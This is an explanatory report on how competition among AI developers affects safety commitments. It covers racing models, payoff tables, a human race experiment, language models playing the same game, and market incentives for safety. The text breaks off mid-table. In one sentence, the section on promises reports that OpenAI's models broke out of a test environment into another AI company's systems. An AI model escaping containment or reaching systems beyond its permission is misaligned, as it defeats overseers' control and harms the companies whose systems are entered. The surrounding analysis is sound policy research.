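# Competition between AI developers: its effect on safety commitments, and who gains when a government removes a rival

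## Who is racing, for what, and what have they promised?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, also train leading models. In this report, "developers" means companies like these, not the far more numerous firms that build products on models they rent.

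Developers sell similar products to the same customers, and some say publicly that those products could cause a catastrophe and that competition limits how careful they can be. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A month later, OpenAI reported in *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing training of its most capable models in September had hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. Both companies have an interest in saying that competition limits their caution, since it excuses any precautions they leave out, so their statements alone cannot establish whether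 it is true.

### What the developers compete for

The most visible contest is for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). The figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them (Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). This lead is new. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end, when OpenAI was still the larger company.

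Customers move quickly to newer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reported. Prices also fall as products become more similar. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of one flagship model by a factor of five in July 2026. A developer that delays a finished model by three months therefore loses much of the period in which that model would have earned the most.

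They also compete for capital. Anthropic's market value reached $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, and OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

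Much of the money goes on computing power. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of its sales. Such commitments make delaying a release expensive even before a rival takes any customers. The competitors also have financial ties to one another. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, a rival developer, and at least $110 billion to Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. Anthropic warned investors that large cloud companies with their own models might favour those models on price or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

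Skilled researchers are another scarce resource, and an early lead helps a company secure them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists talent, along with hardware and data, among the things a company can acquire before its competitors if it moves first. The paper is an early and careful statement of the worry that competition makes AI less safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

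The hardest prize to value is the advantage of building a very capable system first. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, a lead of a few months might widen by itself. This idea is central to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's share prospectus by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely. In his summary, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

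A race, as the term is used here, is competition in which arriving first brings a large extra reward, making it worth giving up some safety for speed. AI development may not be a race in this sense, though it is often called one. Askell and colleagues concede that the extra reward may not exist, because latecomers can copy the leader's research, wait until the market and the rules are clearer, and sometimes do better. Their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. They also point out that developers may have to keep competing to stay ahead, with no finishing line.

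So far the record looks more like the perpetual contest. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 a new model has taken the lead 17 times and typically kept it for about seven weeks (the median), according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Because this is a count of models, it can include a company overtaking itself. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 as successive record holders in late 2024. On the same list, OpenAI's o3 passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 days after Gemini's release on 31 March 2025, though their margins of error overlap. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies, but the date of its tally is unclear.

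The companies with the most capable models are all American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed theirs by an average of seven months since 2023. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by only about four months, and they hold prices down.

Such short leads count against the idea that whoever gets ahead stays ahead, at least so far. But pressure on safety should be strongest when the contest is close, because a developer far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed.

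### The promises, and who enforces them

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions. A safety framework is the document that sets out a developer's safety commitments for its most capable models. Frameworks usually use thresholds, which means the developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and states what it will do once a model has it.

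OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to do so. Other promises carry a condition about competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that, since early 2026, Anthropic's pledge to delay dangerous models has held only while the company believes it has a "significant lead".

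The developer itself is the first to enforce its promises. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

Anthropic has built more of this into its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But the co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together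 can overrule the trust.

Internal bodies of this kind can stop a release, but they are a weaker guarantee than a contract because the company can rewrite its own promise without anyone else's agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into another AI company's systems. A rewrite may either tighten or loosen the rules.

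Buyers are poorly placed to fill the gap. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot judge aviation software. Max Tegmark, who founded the campaign group Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if developers had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. OpenAI now asks for shared standards but leaves open who would enforce them and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation a few hours before OpenAI's proposal.

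### Two ways for restraint to fail

Askell and colleagues describe how companies that would all prefer safer systems might still end up with dangerous ones. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once they have all done so, each holds roughly the place it would have held anyway, but every system is riskier.

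Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two versions of this story. In both, each of two developers, A and B, either holds back, meaning it does its safety work in full, or cuts safety to gain speed. Each cell in the tables below gives A's result first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

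**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts safety | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by cutting safety and 3 by holding back. If B cuts safety, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by holding back. So A cuts safety whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. In the only equilibrium, both cut safety and get 2 each, although both would prefer the outcome where they hold back and get 3 each.

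**Coordination problem**

| | B holds back | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cuts safety | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the reward for cutting safety while the rival holds back is lower than the reward for joint restraint. A developer might rank the results this way if it fears a disaster from its own system more than it values first place. A now does best by matching B, so there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both cut. Which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and cutting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. If the developer who holds back alone gets −3 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed five sixths. Two developers who both want to be careful can then still race if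 each sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will cut safety.

The two problems need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would cut safety even if it knew that B would hold back, so the payoffs have to change. For instance, a penalty of 2 on any developer that cuts safety would make holding back the better choice in every case. In the coordination problem, reliable inspection might be enough.

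Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem loosely enough to cover both tables, though the race to the bottom they describe has a single equilibrium, as in the first. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to cells in the tables: a large shared gain when everyone cooperates, a large shared loss when nobody does, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, and a small gain for whoever defects alone. The fifth is trust, which is *p*. Real developers also interact repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's past behavior. Very rapid progress would weaken that check by making the contest more like a single round.

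It is hard to tell from a developer's own words which table describes its situation. OpenAI's complaint that it does not know its rivals' standards fits the second table best, because there knowing them would change what OpenAI does. But a company in the first table would have good reason to make the same complaint, since it gains if its rivals hold back.

Both tables omit externalities, which are harms or benefits to others that a firm does not consider when it makes a choice. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. A serious AI accident could likewise harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Even two developers who reach their preferred cell may therefore choose less safety than the public would.

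The public can benefit when companies fail to cooperate. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers get lower prices. A race on safety is different because people outside the companies bear some of the harm. The pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason it has not raced to the bottom is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

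### Two separate questions

This report covers how competition between AI developers affects safety, and what happens to the remaining developers when a government removes one of them. A removal is a government action that takes a developer, or one of its models, out of all or part of a market. The United States government did this twice in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and when an export-control order took the company's Claude Fable 5 model offline for 18 days.

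How competition affects safety commitments and who gains when a government removes a rival are separate questions. Customers of a removed product may go to a rival, wait for it to come back, or turn to an open-weight model, but their choices don't show whether the rivals then test more or less. A developer that gains revenue could spend it on safety work or on speed. If several developers remain, they still face the same payoffs from competing with one another. The removal may change those payoffs, though, if developers come to think the excluded company lost its business because it kept a promise.

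## Why would a developer that fears disaster cut safety to keep up?

Whether a real developer faces payoffs like those in the two tables above depends on its lead, its number of rivals, the speed it gains by cutting safety and how much it minds losing. Several models connect these quantities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on economists' models of patent races from 1979 onward, calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism.

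A developer that would be among the victims of its own disaster might be expected to hold back out of fear, so it is less obvious why competition would lead it to cut safety.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and simple model. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is how quickly it could finish if it did no safety work. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

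A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that if *e* is 0.4, a team thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity is high when the winner takes nearly everything and low when second place is still worth having, so a team can have high enmity without disliking its rivals.

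Skipping all safety work adds 1 to a team's score, so one unit of capability equals the head start a team gets by skipping it. If full safety work would take ten months, a lead of 0.1 is a lead of one month.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap between the best team and the runner-up Δ, and the leader's safety *s*. To win, the runner-up has to make up the gap, so its own safety must be below *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

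(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race, which is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Bova and colleagues restate it. Lower levels of safety can also be equilibria, but only if the runner-up threatens to be so reckless that it would regret winning.

Every team in the model fears a disaster, and none would take any risk if it were alone. The leader still cuts safety because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it with an even less safe system.

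Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. This example applies the formula to illustrative numbers that don't come from the paper.

| Who is racing | Lead | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three teams | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The runner-up leaves | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader leaves | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The third team leaves | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

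The risk falls when either of the top two teams leaves, because either departure widens the gap between the leading team and the next one. This result depends on the teams' capabilities. If the third team's capability were 0.78, the leader's departure would leave the other two teams only 0.02 apart, and the risk would rise to 96%.

A company that a government bars from part of its market can stay in the race by continuing to train models. If the lost revenue only slows the leader, so that its capability drops from 0.9 to 0.85, its lead halves and the risk of disaster rises to 90%. With these numbers, weakening the leader is worse than leaving it alone, although removing it altogether would be better.

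As the previous section described, a record on Epoch AI's capability index has typically lasted about seven weeks. Suppose a developer is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival and *e* is 0.5. If full safety work would take 14 weeks, the lead in the formula is 0.5 and the developer could do all of that work. If it would take 70 weeks, the lead is 0.1 and the developer is back at 20% safety. The danger of a short lead therefore depends on how it compares with the time that adequate safety work takes, which nobody knows for the most capable systems.

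Enmity matters as much as the lead. In the example, the risk rises to 90% if *e* is 1 and falls to 60% if *e* is 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues studied a more specific proposal, the Windfall Clause, in which developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. The pledge shrinks the difference between winning and losing. If every developer in the example pledged half the prize, and considered money going to the chosen causes to be 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective value of *e* would fall from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the risk from 80% to 64%. Bova and colleagues find that firms have most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. Its main weakness, they note, is that a winner with that much money might have the power to escape its promise.

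### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random, anywhere between 0 and 1. With *e* at 1 and everything public, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. The extra teams raise the risk because the best two of five are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. A particular extra team may make no difference, like the third one in the example.

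The more surprising result is that information about capabilities adds to the danger. When two teams have capabilities between 0 and 2, skill counts for more than cutting corners. With *e* still at 1, both teams choose full safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and the risk is zero. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both capabilities are public. A team needs to know where it stands to tell when cutting safety would decide the race, and a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it has to cut.

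This seems to conflict with OpenAI's complaint that it must decide without knowing its rivals' standards. But each team in the model chooses only once, so it can't use what it learns to respond to a rival that speeds up. Firms that interact over time can respond, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that they may then gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Armstrong and colleagues also vary only what teams know about who is ahead, not what they know about who is being careful.

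The effect of adding teams also has an exception. More teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The model is easy to criticize because it treats safety work as only slowing a team down and includes no customers who would refuse an unsafe product. It also has one winner and one moment of danger, which fits a race to a finish line better than the series of short-lived leads developers have had so far. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter, but its percentages should not be taken as forecasts.

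### Racing when winning has a negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the worst a winner can expect is to gain nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for outcomes worse than that. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

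Splitting the same total resources among more firms speeds up the industry and raises the chance of catastrophe once someone reaches AGI. A firm without rivals that spends an extra month on safety gets its prize a month later, but a firm with rivals may lose the prize altogether. If, for illustration, each rival has a 2% chance of finishing in any given month, a month's delay carries a 2% chance of losing the prize with one rival and nearly 10% with five. The more rivals a firm has, the stronger its reason to move money from safety to speed.

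In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, published an article about the paper in which Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

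Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that every firm would lose 30 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and losing to a rival is worth −0.4 × 30 = −12. If nobody builds AGI, everyone gets 0, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −12 and joining with an even chance of winning is worth −9, so the firm joins. Two firms can both end up at −9 this way when both could have had 0. This is the coordination problem from the previous section, with larger losses.

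Joining would still be better by 3 if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because staying out would be worth −120 and joining −117. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of when to deploy. In that model, the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so its size does not deter anyone.

The cancellation holds only if the firm believes that its own participation leaves the risk unchanged. If joining raises the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 42%, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 300, joining is worth about −123 and staying out −120. An increase of two percentage points is therefore enough to keep the firm out. How bad a developer thinks a catastrophe would be is a poor guide to whether it will race, because much depends on whether it thinks the danger would be about the same without it. A developer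 that considers itself safer than its rivals may even conclude that taking part lowers the risk. Competing developers could all consider themselves safer than their rivals, even though this can't be true of all of them.

### When money or a promise helps

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because a firm can spend more on safety without falling behind in speed. Above it, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

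The model implies that danger would fall if a developer left and its rivals took over all its resources, because this would reverse the splitting of the industry. A customer switching suppliers is a much smaller change, since the number of firms in the race stays the same when a company loses a contract but keeps its researchers and chips.

In the model, a developer also has a reason to promise restraint. If a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals are less likely to lose the prize in any given month, so they risk less by waiting and slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, everyone can end up better off. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices among the measures that improve welfare only in some environments.

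In the earlier example with three teams, whether the leader benefits from promising safety depends on *e*. Suppose the leader, with a capability of 0.9, could publicly bind itself to full safety. It would lose to the runner-up, which would have only the third team left to beat and would win with a safety of 0.6. The leader values that outcome at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it gets by winning with a safety of 0.2, so it is better off making the promise and losing the race. If *e* is 0.8 instead, the leader is better off without the promise, because winning is worth 0.125 to it and losing after the promise is worth only 0.075.

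The promise also has to be hard to break. Once the runner-up has relaxed to a safety of 0.6, the leader could drop its promise and win with a safety of almost 0.7, which is far better than 0.3. A runner-up that foresees this won't relax. Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so their rivals have a reason to discount the promises in them.

Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a developer may ask for industry-wide regulation because it would relieve the pressure to give up safety. Such a request can therefore be sincere without being public-spirited. In the model, a firm can warn of catastrophe, ask for common rules and spend heavily on speed, all for the same reason. The paper also finds some merit in a cautious AI project run by a government, because it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

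Other models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two players, but each additional player makes the group less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the later paper in which more firms mean more risk, so the opposite results come from the models' different assumptions. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release too early, to gain the advantage of being first, or too late, because they wait for a rival to run into the problems instead. Rivalry can weaken safety in all these models, but none of them supports a general rule that adding a developer increases the risk or that removing one reduces it.

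### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race, rather than the calculating players assumed in models. They recruited volunteers online and paired each with an opponent, and their analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, whatever the opponent did.

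| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their round earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

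Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices. They added the 10% group later.

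The rules may explain part of the first failure. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe move beats an opponent who always chooses Safe. Even with the maximum at 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout and sharing the prize. So the temptation to choose Unsafe once was strong in every group, and a high maximum risk did little to remove it. With a maximum of 10%, there was hardly a dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

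The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each full step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third. One Unsafe move opens a gap of only half a step, which corresponds to an increase of about 16%. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind is slightly in the opposite direction.

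The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from imitation of the opponent, because a player usually falls behind when the opponent has been choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. A safer reading than the one the title suggests is that people tended to respond to unsafe play by playing unsafely themselves.

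That is relevant to companies, since it matches the worry that developers will use a rival's shortcuts to excuse their own. But the experiment can't show that competition makes anyone less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Researchers would need to compare these players with others who faced the same choices alone. The setback also hit only the player who had won, so nobody could be harmed by a rival's recklessness, and the shared catastrophe at the center of the theory was missing. Unlike an online volunteer playing nine rounds, a developer makes choices through boards, lawyers and safety teams over months or years, and its reputation suffers if they go wrong. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute funded Han's work.

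### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave models the same two-player game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). They recorded 60 sequences of play from each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

The people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. These figures don't rank the companies by how careful they are, because two OpenAI models differ by 37 percentage points and "Safe" is only a label in the game.

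The models also differed in what best predicted their Unsafe play. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap in the race, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but it had a different mix of strategies. Individual people varied far more than the copies of any single model, most of which kept to a narrow range of behavior.

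More basically, a model may not understand the game it is playing. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from past moves only 37% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. When they gave it the arithmetic for each round, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. Retelling the same game as a different story moved the rate between zero and about a third. A company's managers might also be sensitive to wording, but they would normally know who was ahead in the race.

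Pham and colleagues then extended the game to three to five players. At first, GPT-5-nano's choices were consistent with a fear of falling behind: it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. After the researchers described its company's executive as having a high appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, with Unsafe chosen 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. The payoffs in each round also changed with group size, so even a steady trend would not have isolated the effect of adding a competitor.

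## Can competition make developers safer?

In the models described so far, safety work only slows a developer down or costs it money. But safety may also attract customers, as it can for cars. The strength of this incentive depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong. If a shop's AI chatbot gives false information, the shop hears complaints and can switch to another AI model. If an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer, and there may have been no smaller accidents to warn buyers.

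Some harms are visible but fall on people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is thinly spread, delayed or hard to trace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that healthy competition did not stop recommendation algorithms from spreading addictive content. Most of those services compete for advertisers' money, so the users who are harmed are not the customers.

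### When customers pay for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one provider trains a language model and rents it to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider suffers neither loss directly.

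The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and chooses how much to sell. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

Suppose one agency makes its chatbot safer. It pays for fewer accidents, so each booking costs it less and it sells more. That pushes prices down and leads its rivals to sell less, so part of its gain comes at their expense. A cartel running all the agencies for their joint profit would subtract the rivals' losses from that gain. An agency acting alone ignores those losses, so it spends more on safety than the cartel would.

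The size of this effect depends on the number of firms, *m*, and on how similar their products are, *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A given cut in accident costs is worth more to a single firm than to the industry as a whole, by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*).

With five firms and *γ* at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. The table below applies Tsoy's formulas to illustrative numbers, keeping *γ* at 0.5. It assumes that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident costs and that the firms still do some safety training themselves. Levels are scaled so that each of two competing firms would choose 100.

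| Competing firms | Safety level each firm chooses | Level that maximizes industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

As the number of firms grows, each chooses less safety, because it sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer. Firms still always choose more safety than would maximize the industry's profit, and the gap widens as more firms compete. Tsoy's result that competition raises safety spending above the industry's optimum therefore doesn't mean that adding competitors makes products safer.

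The industry's optimum is also a low standard for judging how much firms spend. If we also count customers' gains from cheaper products, firms in this example spend too little when there are fewer than seven of them and too much when there are more than seven. Even that measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

The provider gains from safety work only through the fees it charges its customers. It negotiates those fees after it has paid for training, and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. If it gets half, safety work worth a dollar to its customers brings it 50 cents, so it does too little of it. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone. The problem is worse when the provider charges for each unit of text instead of a flat subscription, because this raises a customer's cost for every sale. Higher costs make the customer less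 competitive, so it agrees to pay less.

Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because another effect encourages it to invest more. Part of what each competing firm gains from safety is taken from its rivals, so the firms value safety more than the industry as a whole does and will pay higher fees for a safer model. This effect can outweigh the loss from bargaining only if the provider does so much training that the firms add none of their own. That happens when the provider has enough customers, because its training benefits all of them at once.

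In Tsoy's model, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position when they sell to businesses, and the competition that raises safety spending is between their customers. If several providers compete, the firms have a better alternative when they negotiate, so fees fall, but the amount of safety training stays the same. The model therefore gives no reason to expect competition between developers to make their AI models safer or less safe. A firm that switches to an open-weight model has to do all the additional safety training itself, and generally ends up with a less safe product.

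Regulation can raise safety in the model, which assumes perfect enforcement:

- **A minimum for the firms' products** has no effect if the market already meets it. If it is higher, the firms do more training and the provider does at least as much as before.
- **A minimum for the provider's model** lets the firms cut back their own training, but never by enough to reduce total safety. A moderate minimum can even raise the industry's profit, because the provider was doing too little.
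- **Fines for accidents** raise safety but reduce profits.
- **Subsidies** raise both safety and profits at public expense, as long as they go to whoever does the additional training.

If a minimum safety standard is too strict, firms may give up the technology or its provider may leave the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider recovers the cost by charging the firms higher fees.

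Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. His argument works for accidents that happen often enough to affect a firm's costs and that someone can trace to the firm. A disaster that has never happened doesn't appear in those costs, and if it were large enough to bankrupt the firm, most of the loss would fall on others.

### When buyers find out

Under competition, a developer that cuts safety could also lose sales to a rival if buyers found out. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this possibility in a model of a race between two firms. In each round, the firms divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe firm pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. However, with probability *p*, buyers discover that an unsafe firm has ignored safety, and it sells nothing in that round. Its rival then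 gets the whole market if it is safe.

A firm's expected earnings in one round are:

| Firm's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *p*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *pb* − *c* |
| Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p*²)*b*/2 |

With *s* = 1.5, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no chance of discovery, these formulas give exactly the round payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han later used in their experiment, so their participants never faced the risk of discovery. The next table keeps these values of *s*, *b* and *c* and shows what happens as that risk rises.

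| Chance of discovery | Both safe | Safe firm, unsafe rival | Unsafe firm, safe rival | Both unsafe |
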